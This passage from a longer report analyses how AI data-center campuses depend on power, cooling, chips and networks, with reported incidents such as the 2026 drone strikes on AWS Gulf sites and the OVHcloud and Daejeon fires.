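The wait for turbines supports his doubts. In July, S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) put delivery times at five years. Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026) reported that by August GE Vernova, the largest of the three main manufacturers by backlog, had orders for 116 gigawatts and was offering delivery in 2031. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 gigawatts, and Mitsubishi had one of 35 gigawatts for its large turbines.

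Smaller equipment can arrive sooner. S&P Global (2025) put the lead time for new aeroderivative turbines at 12 to 18 months, although Tom's Hardware's *Turbine shortage threatens AI datacenters as wait times stretch into 2030* later reported that supply was running out. Large diesel generators took 8 to 28 weeks to arrive in 2025, and unusual models took up to 36. Replacing a large turbine could therefore take longer than replacing a transformer, while replacing a diesel generator might take only a few months.

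A plant with many small turbines loses a smaller share of its output when one is knocked out. One AI developer ordered 29 aeroderivative turbines with a combined output of nearly a gigawatt, or about 34 megawatts each, so losing one would reduce supply by about 3 percent. A plant without a grid connection needs at least one spare turbine to cover failures, and preferably another to cover maintenance.

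A campus running without the grid must also balance supply and demand itself. A training job can sharply raise or cut its power use within seconds, and an isolated campus has only its own equipment to absorb the change, while a large grid has many power stations. *Dark Gigawatts* (Occam Edge) describes an arrangement in which the UPS responds in under a second, larger batteries at the power plant respond within seconds, and reserve turbines take over within minutes. The swings can damage the equipment that handles them. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that batteries, generators and cooling systems are failing or wearing out far sooner than expected.

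A gas plant makes the campus less dependent on the grid, but it needs a steady supply of fuel. At an assumed efficiency of 40 percent, a gigawatt plant would burn about 5.7 million cubic meters of gas a day. It would normally receive this through a pipeline and store little or none on site. If the gas supply fails, no turbine can run, including the spares, unless it can also burn a liquid fuel and the campus has enough of it.

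Two cases from July 2026 show that on-site power can be delayed or fail without an attack. A state official rejected a pipeline intended to supply fuel cells at a planned 2.5-gigawatt campus, a decision that could contribute to a delay of years. A week later, a much smaller off-grid data center in Virginia lost its turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators. Its owner had avoided the wait for a grid connection but still needed the generators as backup.

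### Running for months without the grid

Backup generators rarely run for long. Microsoft said in its *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) that its own ran for less than three hours a year, only for testing. Caterpillar expects its standby generators to run for about 200 hours in a typical year and 500 at most. Three months of continuous operation would take 2,160 hours, more than four times that maximum.

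The generators could run for more than 500 hours. Caterpillar's *Application of Cat Generator Sets* (2013) says that they will supply power for as long as an outage lasts, but that heavier use may bring forward servicing and overhauls. The company advises customers to plan for extended outages so that they can take individual machines out of service. The 3-megawatt model is rated at 2.5 megawatts for continuous use, so the hypothetical campus's 334 generators could supply only 835 megawatts at that rating, even if all of them worked. If each ran for an average of 10,000 hours between failures, the figure the textbook uses for generators in continuous service, one of the 334 would break down about every 30 hours.

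Running at full load for three months would also take about 580 million liters of diesel. Pollution rules could be another obstacle because US regulators certify this generator model for emergency use only, though a government might relax the limits in wartime. More realistically, the campus could use its generators to keep essential systems and a few halls running while crews repair the grid connection.

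A full power plant on site offers better protection if the campus also has a working grid connection. SemiAnalysis lists backup power as one possible use for the gas plant at a campus that started on gas and later connected to the grid. Such a plant could run the campus for months after a substation is lost if it can carry the whole load, operate without the grid, and deliver power to the halls through undamaged switchgear. It would need a gas supply throughout.

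## Cooling: chillers, cooling towers, pumps and liquid loops

A chip hall that loses cooling has to stop almost as soon as one that loses power. Liquid-cooled chips can overheat in less than a minute, but protective controls slow them down and then switch them off. In outages that companies and laboratories have described, most of the equipment worked again once cooling returned. New chillers and cooling towers take roughly 5 to 10 months to arrive, compared with two to four years for a large transformer.

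### From the cold plate to the outside air

Heat from the processors first enters the cold plates, which are metal plates that carry coolant. Davis (2026) reports in *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance* that operators are settling on a coolant of 75 percent water and 25 percent propylene glycol. Purified water would carry heat better, but it picks up metal from the equipment and needs closer monitoring. Maintenance crews also know the glycol mixture from older cooling systems.

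Cold plates usually cover only the hottest components. Davis and Bizo (2023) estimate in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* that these parts produce 70 to 80 percent of a server's heat and that air removes the rest. By that estimate, a 100-kilowatt rack still gives off 20 to 30 kilowatts to the air, two or three times as much as an entire ordinary rack. AI halls therefore also need air handlers, which blow air across coils carrying cold water.

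From the rack, the coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. Heat passes through the exchanger's thin metal walls into the water of the facility loop, which carries it out of the hall. The two liquids don't mix. *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System* (Schulz and Ye, 2026) describes this arrangement for racks of more than 200 kilowatts. Small CDUs fit inside a rack and seldom have a backup. Large sites tend to use units of several hundred kilowatts or more, each serving one or more rows, and Davis found that these sites commonly install one or two spares.

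The facility loop often carries warm water to a chiller, where the water loses heat by boiling a refrigerant at low pressure. A compressor then squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than its surroundings, so it can release the heat and condense. A chiller is air-cooled if it releases the heat through fans and water-cooled if it uses a cooling tower.

A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans and no refrigerant. It can cool the water only to a few degrees above the outside temperature. A cooling tower can cool it further because evaporation removes extra heat, though evaporation helps less in humid weather.

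The choice between them depends on how cold the coolant has to be. *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research from ASHRAE, the engineering society that publishes the industry's cooling guidelines, lists standard supply temperatures from 20 to 50°C. On a 35°C day, a dry cooler can supply water at 45°C, but supplying it at 20°C takes a chiller. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) simulated a warm-water-cooled data center that used no water on site and 37.9 percent less energy than an air-cooled version. Manufacturers also sell chillers that run hot enough to work with dry coolers. Johnson Controls says this pairing can save millions of gallons of cooling-tower water a year (Megaproject, *Johnson Controls highlights data center cooling innovations at AHR 2026*, 2026).

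These designs put different amounts of equipment outdoors. Water-cooled chillers can sit inside a plant building, with only the cooling towers in the open. Air-cooled chillers and dry coolers normally stand on roofs or in yards, and dry coolers can take up a lot of space because they rely on air alone. Every design needs some outdoor equipment because the heat must go into the outside air. Dry designs keep working if the water supply fails.

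### The flow needed for a gigawatt

The heat that a stream of water can carry follows from a short equation:

Q = m c ΔT

Q is the heat removed each second, in watts. The mass of water flowing past each second is m, and c is the energy that warms one kilogram of it by one kelvin (K), which is the same size as a degree Celsius. For water, c is about 4,186 joules. ΔT is the rise in the water's temperature. If a campus has to remove one gigawatt with water that warms by 10 K:

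m = 1,000,000,000 W ÷ (4,186 J/kg·K × 10 K) ≈ 23,900 kg per second

That is about 24 tonnes of water a second across the campus. Letting the water warm by 20 K would halve the required flow, but the water would have to start colder or the chips would run hotter.

Dense racks need liquid cooling because air holds far less heat per liter than water. By the same equation, a 100-kilowatt rack needs about 2.4 liters of water a second at a 10 K rise in coolant temperature, or more than 8,000 liters of air.

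The loop circulates 24 tonnes of water a second but reuses it, so the campus consumes far less. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes nearly 60 times as much energy as warming it by 10 K, so cooling towers that removed the whole gigawatt by evaporation would lose about 0.4 tonnes a second, or 36,000 cubic meters a day. They would also need some extra water to replace what operators regularly drain to stop minerals from building up.

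No practical pump or pipe could handle the whole flow. At a typical speed of two meters a second, a single pipe would have to be almost four meters across, so engineers divide the work among many parallel units. Bray's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* describes a 4-megawatt block served by three coolant distribution units (CDUs). At that ratio, a gigawatt would take 250 blocks with 750 CDUs, each moving about 32 kilograms of water a second, before counting any spares. One failed CDU would affect around 0.1 percent of the campus, as long as the others don't depend on the same pipes, power supply or controls.

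### How fast the chips heat up

A chip that loses its cooling warms at a rate equal to its power divided by the heat its materials can absorb. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) works this out for a 5-kilowatt computing unit that weighs 25 kilograms:

5,000 W ÷ (25 kg × 500 J/kg·K) = 0.4 K per second

If the unit normally runs 25 K below its limit, it reaches the limit in about a minute. The example comes from a design for data centers in space, but the same calculation applies on the ground.

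*Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, 2017) reports how quickly processors overheated when both coolant pumps were turned off on a working rack of 14 liquid-cooled servers. At full load, the most powerful processors reached their 87°C limit and began to slow down after 23 seconds when the coolant started at 45°C, and after 34 seconds when it started at 20°C. At a quarter of full load, these times rose to 56 and 82 seconds. Reducing the load therefore delayed overheating more than starting with colder coolant did.

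When the researchers turned off only one of the two pumps, the flow fell by about a third and the servers kept running as before. The rack held only a third of the servers the pumps could serve, but they calculated that a full rack would also have stayed below the limit.

The processors tested were rated at 160 watts at most. A current AI chip can use 1,000 watts or more, so it may have less time before it overheats, depending on the size of its cold plate and how close to the limit it normally runs. ASHRAE's figure of about 30 seconds appears to come from the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation. When ASHRAE asked for proposals in late 2025, nobody had published acceptable rates of temperature rise for liquid-cooled AI servers.

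Cooling designs differ widely in how long they allow before the servers have to slow down or stop:

| Cooling design | Time after cooling or coolant flow stops | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Air | At least 1 minute, often several | ASHRAE |
| Cold plates, measured at full load | 23 to 34 seconds | Alkharabsheh and colleagues |
| Cold plates, estimate | Seconds | Davis and Bizo |
| Cold plates with a coolant that boils | 30 to 60 seconds | Davis and Bizo |
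| Servers in a tank of liquid | Minutes, often tens of minutes | Davis and Bizo |

Air-cooled servers last longer because they produce less heat for their mass, and the air in the hall also has to warm up. A tank gives the most time because it holds so much liquid.

An overheating chip first throttles, lowering its own speed to produce less heat. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) gives a throttling threshold of about 85°C for the V100, an older Nvidia GPU, and reports that air-cooled AI chips normally run at 50 to 72°C. Changing a GPU's speed takes about 50 milliseconds, so throttling can act much faster than the chip heats up. In the 2017 experiment, throttling stopped the temperature from rising. If throttling isn't enough, the server shuts down.

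### Keeping the coolant moving

Cooling can fail even when the computers have power. Chiller and cooling tower motors typically connect directly to the site's grid supply, and protective devices disconnect them when the voltage drops, according to *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026). Most data centers have a UPS for the computers but not for the cooling. During a blackout, the cooling stays off until the generators supply power, which can take up to a minute, while the chips keep producing heat on battery power. Air-cooled halls can usually tolerate this, but halls with cold plates may not.

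Alkharabsheh and colleagues recommend putting the coolant pumps on a UPS, and the pumps need little power compared with the chips. Bray, who manages liquid-cooling products for the manufacturer Vertiv, says a UPS of 90 to 120 kilovolt-amperes can protect the CDUs for a 4-megawatt block. That rating is equal to around 3 percent of the heat the CDUs remove. Backing up the chillers as well would take far larger batteries. Overheating is less of a problem in training halls without a UPS, because the chips stop producing heat as soon as the power fails.

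If the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, the water in the pipes warms gradually, and a tank of chilled water can extend the time before it gets too warm. Five minutes may be enough for the chillers to restart. At the flow calculated above, cooling a gigawatt for that long would take about 7,200 tonnes of stored water, or nearly three Olympic pools. An hour would take 86,000 tonnes.

Ice storage is more compact than chilled-water storage because a kilogram of ice absorbs about eight times as much heat when it melts as a kilogram of water does when it warms by 10 K. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* notes that ice systems usually cost more per unit of energy stored, and that thermal storage in general works best over a daily cycle. Thermal storage could cover a restart or a short repair, but it couldn't replace destroyed chillers for weeks. Stored cold water can cool the chips only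 if the pumps and CDUs can deliver it.

### Why most chips survive

In May 2026, temperatures rose in one of Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia, and the servers shut down automatically to prevent damage. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), which reproduces the company's status updates, shows that the trouble began at 4:20 p.m. Pacific time on May 7. Amazon restored power to some of the equipment within five hours, but the cooling didn't return to its earlier capacity until 1:50 p.m. the next day, 21.5 hours after the start. Most of the affected virtual servers and storage volumes then recovered, though a few were still out of service that evening. Amazon did not say whether heat had damaged any hardware.

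The company brought the racks back in stages as cooling became available. This slowed the recovery, but restarting everything at once could have overheated the hall again.

In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data center in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading on CME Group's exchanges for more than 10 hours, although the building never lost power. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that staff had failed to follow the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, which overloaded the system. CME said the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse and caused several chillers to fail. Temperatures passed 100°F (38°C), according to Particle.news' *CyrusOne Adds Backup Cooling After CME Trading Outage*. CME had a backup site near New York but chose not to use it because it expected a short outage. It later restarted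 its trading system in the same building.

A faulty UPS shut down all the chillers and water pumps at Brookhaven National Laboratory's data center (Brookhaven National Laboratory, 2025). Staff turned off computers to reduce the heat, then restarted the equipment once power and cooling returned.

These cases suggest that losing cooling usually disables chips and seldom destroys them, but they are weaker evidence of how many chips a large AI campus might lose. The published accounts don't describe any of the three sites as a hall of dense liquid-cooled AI racks, and companies have little reason to publicize damaged hardware. The 2017 experiment doesn't settle the question either, because the researchers restarted the pumps to avoid damaging the processors.

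Some sources do say that a cooling failure can damage hardware. Tech Monitor's (2019) headline about an Amazon outage in Tokyo said that a cooling failure "cooks" hardware, though only a small percentage of the servers had shut down. Davis and Bizo list chip damage as a possible result of losing coolant flow, alongside throttling and shutdown. Bray claims that 30 seconds without cooling is enough for permanent damage. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment, in which throttling held the temperature steady, and Vertiv sells the backup equipment Bray recommends. Such damage could still occur if a sensor or the protective controls failed. Even chips that survive may fail sooner if they stay very hot for a long time.

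Leaks are a clearer danger. Water-based coolant that escapes inside a server can short-circuit the electronics immediately, and Davis and Bizo say the owner typically has to replace the hardware. The coolant may also spill onto other servers in the rack. Everything else on the same coolant loop will probably have to shut down for the repair, so one leak can destroy a few servers and disable many more. Some systems keep the coolant below atmospheric pressure, so that a small hole lets air in rather than liquid out. Others use a fluid that doesn't conduct electricity.

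### Replacement and rented cooling

Linesight's *Supply chain* (2026), from a construction consultancy that surveyed suppliers in the second quarter of the year, gives these lead times for cooling equipment:

| Equipment and region | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Chillers, air handlers and cooling towers, worldwide | About 20 to 43 weeks |
| Cooling equipment, United States and Canada | About 26 to 40 weeks, early 2026 |
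| Prefabricated cooling modules, United States and Canada | About 38 weeks since 2025, up from 32 in 2024 |
| Air handlers, United States and Canada | About 24 weeks since 2025 |
| Air handlers, Asia-Pacific and the Gulf | 21 to 22 weeks, early 2026 |

Linesight doesn't list pumps separately. Pumps in common sizes should be easier to find than chillers because many industries use them, but a large pump built for one site could still take months.

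Cooling equipment arrives sooner than transformers partly because more factories make it and its designs are more standardized. Linesight describes the supply as tight but stable, though 30 percent of the data-center operators in Uptime Institute's *Data Center Spending and Supply Chain Survey* (2026) named cooling equipment among the items that supply problems would affect most over the next two to three years. Fewer named servers or switchgear. A campus that lost hundreds of chillers would need far more than a normal replacement order and might have to wait for several factories to make them.

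Backup power for the cooling could take longer to replace than the cooling equipment. Linesight estimates lead times of 100 to 105 weeks for large generators in the United States and Canada, while another estimate gave 8 to 28 weeks for large diesel units in 2025.

Rented chillers can fill part of the gap. The manufacturer Trane rents out air-cooled units that each remove up to 2 megawatts of heat (Trane, 2026). Removing a full gigawatt would take 500 units, more than any rental company is likely to have available at short notice, but 50 could support a tenth of the campus. Each unit needs electricity, outdoor space and a connection to the facility loop. An operator can save time by installing the valves and power connections in advance. CyrusOne brought in additional equipment to restore cooling at its Aurora site in 2025.

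The operator can also match the computing load to the remaining cooling. If a third of the chillers still work, it could run about a third of the chips at full power, or more of them at lower speeds. Cold weather helps because dry coolers and cooling towers can then remove more heat without chillers. Racks that accept warm water could be cooled this way for much of the year, if the site has enough coolers and towers and pipes that let the water bypass the chillers.

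## Chip halls and the networks that join them

Most of the cost of a campus is in the equipment inside its chip halls. Power or cooling failures usually leave it intact, but fire, smoke and water can ruin it, even when the fire starts in a battery rather than a server. Replacing all the chips in a gigawatt campus would cost tens of billions of dollars and could take a long time. The data and models are much easier to protect, because an operator can keep copies elsewhere.

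### What a hall holds and what it costs

A chip hall contains rows of racks, the switches that connect them, and the last stages of the power and cooling systems. Each rack holds GPUs and the general-purpose processors that prepare their work, along with memory, drives and network parts. Nvidia's newest rack, Vera Rubin, has 72 GPUs and uses up to 220 kilowatts, compared with about 142 for the late version of its predecessor, Blackwell.

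The investment research firm Bernstein priced a Vera Rubin rack at $9.1 million in June 2026. That total included about $4 million for the GPUs, $3.2 million for memory and storage, $1.3 million for network parts, and $0.3 million for power and cooling inside the rack, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. 观点网's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026) reports that Bernstein had lowered its estimate to $7.52 million by October, mainly because of new assumptions about memory prices and storage.

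A gigawatt campus would hold about 3,557 of these racks, according to Bernstein's June analysis. At the October price they would cost $26.7 billion. A hypothetical 150-megawatt building would hold about 530, worth $4 billion.

BofA Global Research estimates that a whole campus costs $49 billion per gigawatt to build, with 78 percent going to computing and network equipment, according to Reuters' *Data center spending to more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates $41 billion, with about two thirds going to that equipment. Bernstein's October estimates range from $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the type of chip.

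Some of the gap comes from whether a gigawatt means server power or total power. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. Prices also change quickly. Bernstein's figure for a Vera Rubin campus fell from about $47 billion to $39.5 billion between June and October.

An older Bernstein estimate, for Blackwell racks, shows how the money divides among the parts. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports the shares, and the dollar amounts below follow from its total of $35 billion per gigawatt:

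| Part of the campus | Share of cost | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | $13.7 billion |
| Networks | 13% | $4.6 billion |
| Generators and turbines | 6% | $2.1 billion |
| Transformers | 5% | $1.8 billion |
| UPS | 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Cooling | 4% | $1.4 billion |

The rest pays for the other server parts, the buildings, the land and smaller electrical and mechanical items. BofA's figures for most kinds of support equipment are lower, at $0.1 to $1.1 billion per gigawatt each. By either set of figures, the equipment that can stop a campus costs far less than the chips that depend on it.

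### How fire, smoke and water reach the servers

The automatic shutdown that saves chips when cooling fails doesn't protect them from a fire. Heat melts connectors and insulation some distance from the flames. Soot can conduct electricity between contacts that should stay separate, and burning plastic gives off acidic gases that corrode metal. Server fans and air handlers can spread the smoke well beyond the burning room. Water short-circuits powered equipment, though a server that is already off may work again if crews dry and clean it soon enough.

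Two large fires, at the French cloud company OVHcloud and at a South Korean government data center, show how damage to backup power can lead to the loss of servers.

The OVHcloud fire broke out on the ground floor of the SBG2 building in Strasbourg on the night of March 9, 2021. It quickly spread through the whole building, according to BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du stockage de données OVH* (2022), the official French accident investigation. It partly destroyed four of the twelve rooms in the neighboring SBG1. Firefighters brought it under control at about 10 a.m., after the site had lost its grid supply and a fireboat had joined them.

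The company's founder, Octave Klaba, said that when firefighters arrived, their thermal cameras showed two UPS units burning. One had been serviced the day before, Data Center Dynamics' *OVH fire Octave Klaba says UPS systems were ablaze* reports. Investigators did not establish the cause. Sensors had recorded a change in moisture near the UPS, but Data Center Dynamics' *OVHcloud SBG2 fire report reveals water was detected near power inverters* quotes the investigators as saying they could not tell whether this was real humidity or a measurement error.

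The building made the fire worse. The local fire service found wooden ceilings that could resist fire for only an hour, no automatic extinguishing system, and two inner courtyards that acted as chimneys, according to a summary on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network engineers. The site also had no switch that could cut all the power. The utility's staff arrived at 1:20 a.m. but could not disconnect the site until 3:28, and the UPS equipment stayed live even then.

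OVHcloud told AFP that the fire affected 12,000 to 16,000 clients, some only temporarily. Others lost data permanently. The fire burned only two of the site's four data centers, but all four stayed out of service until at least the following week.

The South Korean fire began on September 26, 2025, while workers were replacing lithium-ion batteries in a fifth-floor server room at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon. It took nearly 22 hours to extinguish (The Korea Times, 2025). The state audit agency later blamed two unlicensed subcontractors, who had not turned off the power to the battery rack. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) adds that an official had refused a fire safety inspection five months before the fire because the server rooms were a security zone.

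The building's gas fire-suppression system had gone off but did little, because lithium batteries produce their own oxygen as they burn, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored*. Staff asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment for fear of damaging it, which gave the fire more time.

The fire directly damaged 96 of the center's 647 computer systems, and staff shut down the other 551 to protect them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. Cooling and humidity control were working again within about a day and a half, but services took 95 days to recover fully. The government had first expected to need up to a month to restore the damaged core systems. After two weeks, it had restored 238 services out of a revised total of 709, according to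 The Asia Business Daily's *238 Systems Restored After NIRA Fire... Recovery Rate at 33.6%*. Auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million) including social costs, nearly six times the center's own estimate.

An AI training hall would avoid some of that delay. The Daejeon center ran hundreds of different public services, while a training hall may run one job on thousands of nearly identical racks, so its software should be simpler to restart. But the lost hardware would cost far more. Training halls without a UPS also have no large battery rooms to catch fire, though some may have batteries in the racks.

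### Replacing the chips

An owner who lost a hall would have to buy replacement chips in a tight market. Nvidia told investors in May 2026 that Vera Rubin supply would be limited throughout the product's life, according to a headline listed under 董's *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元，每年电力成本13亿美元*. A shortage of one type of memory could also limit production, according to the June report on Bernstein's analysis, which said the price of flash storage had risen about elevenfold since April 2023.

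Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had delivered computing capacity equal to roughly 15 million H100 processors by late 2025. The largest campus in November 2026 had the equivalent of almost 1.5 million, so replacing its computing capacity would take about a tenth of that total.

When chips are short, manufacturers choose whose orders to fill first. A company with large orders could redirect chips meant for a campus under construction, which would probably be the fastest way to re-equip a damaged one. A smaller owner might have to wait for new chips. Governments can also change which customers are supplied first. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets officials put contracts they consider vital to national defense ahead of others.

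Export controls limit some buyers further. The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, though the Trump administration decided to permit sales of the H200, which is older than Blackwell. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* notes that the H200 comes in individual servers rather than complete racks, so the buyer has to add the network that joins them. A Chinese operator that replaced newer racks with these servers would get less computing capacity from the same amount of electricity.

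Newer chips can make up for part of a loss. By Bernstein's figures, a Vera Rubin rack performs 3.5 times as many low-precision calculations per second as a Blackwell rack, so about 290 new racks could match 1,000 old ones. They would cost $2.2 billion at the October price. But each new rack needs more power and cooling than a Blackwell rack, and an older hall may need new electrical feeds and pipes to run them.

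### Moving the chips that survive

If the chips survive but the campus can't run them, the owner can repair the site or move the racks. Relocation became a practical question for Yandex's supercomputers after the October strikes. Moving racks works only if another site has spare power and liquid cooling, and Van Nieuwerburgh notes that many existing data centers need extensive retrofits before they can hold dense AI racks. The Information reports that even planned AI sites have had delays in installing water cooling and getting new chips to work.

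Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply that a gigawatt campus holds about 5,850 Blackwell racks. If crews could disconnect, transport and reinstall 50 a day, a hypothetical rate, moving them all would take about four months, while a large transformer may take two to four years to replace. Owners would more likely divide the racks among several sites or move only the newest ones, because few would have a spare gigawatt of capacity elsewhere.

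The owner would care more about speed than about the price of electricity at the new site. In a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a one-year delay costs a US data center more than doubling its electricity price would. Idle chips also lose value as better ones come out. Bernstein's analysts assume that chips have a working life of six years, in which case a campus that waits two years for a transformer loses a third of its chips' working life.

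### The networks inside a campus

Inside a rack, short copper links join the GPUs closely enough for them to work almost as one machine. Longer connections use glass fiber, with an optical module at each end that converts between electrical signals and light. Switches, usually arranged in layers, pass data from rack to rack so that any GPU can reach any other in a few steps. BofA estimates that networks cost $4.8 million per megawatt, making them the second most expensive part of a data center after the servers.

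Large training runs need these networks because the chips must share corrections to the model's parameters at the end of every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of corrections at 16 bits each comes to two terabytes, and a run repeats the exchange many thousands of times. If the network fails, the chips may still have power and cooling but can't continue the run together. In the meantime, operators could give each building separate, smaller jobs, or have it serve users if its outside connection works.

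Industry surveys track wait times for transformers closely, but public figures on wait times for network equipment are harder to find. A campus uses many switches and optical modules, so its operator is likely to have spares for ordinary failures. Replacing a whole building's network would be harder, because the operator would be competing with every new AI campus for the same specialized parts.

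Repairing fiber takes skilled labor more than rare materials. Technicians have to match the strands on each side of the break, fuse the glass ends and test every joint. A cable between buildings can contain hundreds or thousands of strands. Some cables hold their fibers in flat ribbons of twelve, which a machine can fuse in one operation, so joining 1,728 strands would take 144 operations at each splice point. With a replacement cable in stock, the repair is more likely to take days than months.

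### Training across several campuses

Operators can also spread a training run over several campuses, which reduces the dependence on any one site but makes the links between them more important. The DiLoCo method (distributed low-communication training) cuts the amount of data the campuses need to exchange. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) describes the sites as "islands" of computing, each with its own copy of the model. Each island trains alone for a number of steps, then the islands combine their changes and continue from the result.

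Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated the fiber link that such a run would need. Over 1,000 kilometers, one wavelength of light could carry 52 billion values a second at 16 bits each, or 158 billion at 5 bits. Sending a trillion-parameter update would therefore take about 19 seconds at 16 bits and 6 seconds at 5 bits. If a training step takes five seconds, a single wavelength is too slow to exchange updates after every step, but easily fast enough to do so every 50 steps, or about every four minutes. A fiber can carry many wavelengths at once, so capacity need not rule out training over long distances.

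The simulation also tested interrupted links, using a tiny network of 22,000 parameters. When sites missed 2 percent of the exchanges, the final error rose by 0.8 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. Missing 10 percent raised it by 2.4 percent. Missing 20 to 25 percent raised it by 6.7 percent if the outages were short and 15.9 percent if they were long. In a single early-stage run with a 70-million-parameter language model, missing 20 percent worsened the result by only about 2 percent, whether the outages were short or long. Neither test covers a site that disappears permanently from a run at the scale of a leading model.

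Researchers have tested the method on larger models, but not the largest. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites successful training of models with up to 10 billion parameters, with up to 500 times less communication. It also notes that most studies compare how well the models predict text, and few check how they perform on tasks after further training. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* calculates that splitting training among a few well-connected islands would add very little computing work, but it relies on a simulator because the true overhead for leading models is unknown. At Google, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) present a version meant to withstand failures during the main phase of training in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

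In late 2025, Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm for the next two years, because individual campuses were growing fast enough to hold the largest runs. That forecast was far from certain, since using several sites lets companies draw on spare power in different places. The effect of losing one campus would depend on how the run is set up. If four equal campuses exchange results at every step, losing one stops the other three until the operator reorganizes the job. If they work independently, the remaining three could in principle continue at about three quarters of the original speed.

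### Chips, stored data and model weights

Losing a hall can mean losing the chips, the data stored there, and the model weights, which are the parameters adjusted during training. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, which fit on a single large drive, and Reddy's simulated link could copy them to a distant site in under half a minute. A checkpoint for resuming training is several times larger because it also includes the running totals that guide later adjustments to the weights, but it is still easy to copy.

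Stored data includes training material, software, research results and users' records. It can be much larger than the weights and changes constantly, so a week-old copy may be missing a lot. The fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon destroyed data, which shows that even professional operators and their customers don't always keep usable copies elsewhere. A second copy in the same building, or in a neighboring hall that shares its fire risk, offers little protection.

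Each copy of the weights is another place from which someone could steal the model, so an AI company may prefer a few well-guarded copies at distant sites to many scattered ones. Two or three would be enough to preserve the model if an entire campus were lost. The company would still need working chips to run it, either at its other campuses or rented from someone else.

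## What the strikes of 2026 damaged and how recovery went

Strikes in 2026 damaged data centers in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Iran, Russia and Ukraine. The most detailed accounts are of the damage to Amazon in the Gulf and Yandex in Russia. Much of the work from the damaged sites resumed elsewhere, but the sites faced months of repairs or waiting for equipment. Some customers permanently lost data they had stored nowhere else. Yandex says its AI supercomputers survived.

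### The damage to Amazon's Gulf sites

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centers into regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are sets of one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network equipment. The zones of a region are all within 100 kilometers of each other, and fast data links join them (Chan, *Iran’s revenge*, 2026). If one zone fails, customers who keep copies of their software and data in another can keep working.

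AWS's *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026), the company's public service log, puts the first strike on its UAE region at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1. The strike started a fire, and firefighters cut power to the building and shut off its generators. Five hours later, AWS was still waiting for permission to restore power. During that time the site could not use its backup power, whether or not the strike had damaged it.

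The other two UAE zones kept running that day. Amazon's main storage service worked normally because it can withstand the loss of one zone. But customers who needed to replace lost servers had to compete for capacity in the surviving zones, and some had to wait or accept a different type of server. Others had internet addresses attached to servers in the failed zone and couldn't transfer them to working ones. Amazon took about 13 hours to change its software to allow this.

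Around 10 a.m. on March 2, a second UAE zone and a zone in Bahrain lost power at almost the same time. With two of the three UAE zones impaired, customers often couldn't read or save files, and they couldn't start new servers anywhere in the region. Servers already running in the third zone mostly kept working.

Amazon then confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a facility in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from fire suppression. In an earlier update, it had said that recovery would require repairs to the buildings and to the cooling and power systems.

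Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that Amazon generally sets up its services so that losing one data center has little effect. Other data centers in the same zone can take over, though losing several could leave too little capacity for the workload. Two direct hits in the UAE were enough to impair two zones.

The outages soon disrupted services the public used. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists disruptions at three large UAE banks, two payment companies and the ride and delivery service Careem. It also reports that the Uptime Institute, an industry research group, considers the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. Chan describes the disruption as localized and limited compared with earlier AWS software failures, which caused outages around the world. The damage hit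 Gulf customers hard, but most of AWS's other regions kept working.

Amazon's engineers began restoring services through software before anyone had repaired the buildings. They updated the storage service to run on the remaining equipment, and by March 3 customers could save new files and read them back. Many older files were still unavailable, and Amazon said recovering them fully would depend on restoring the damaged infrastructure.

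### From hours to months

Amazon's estimates of how long the UAE region would take to recover grew longer as the extent of the damage became clear:

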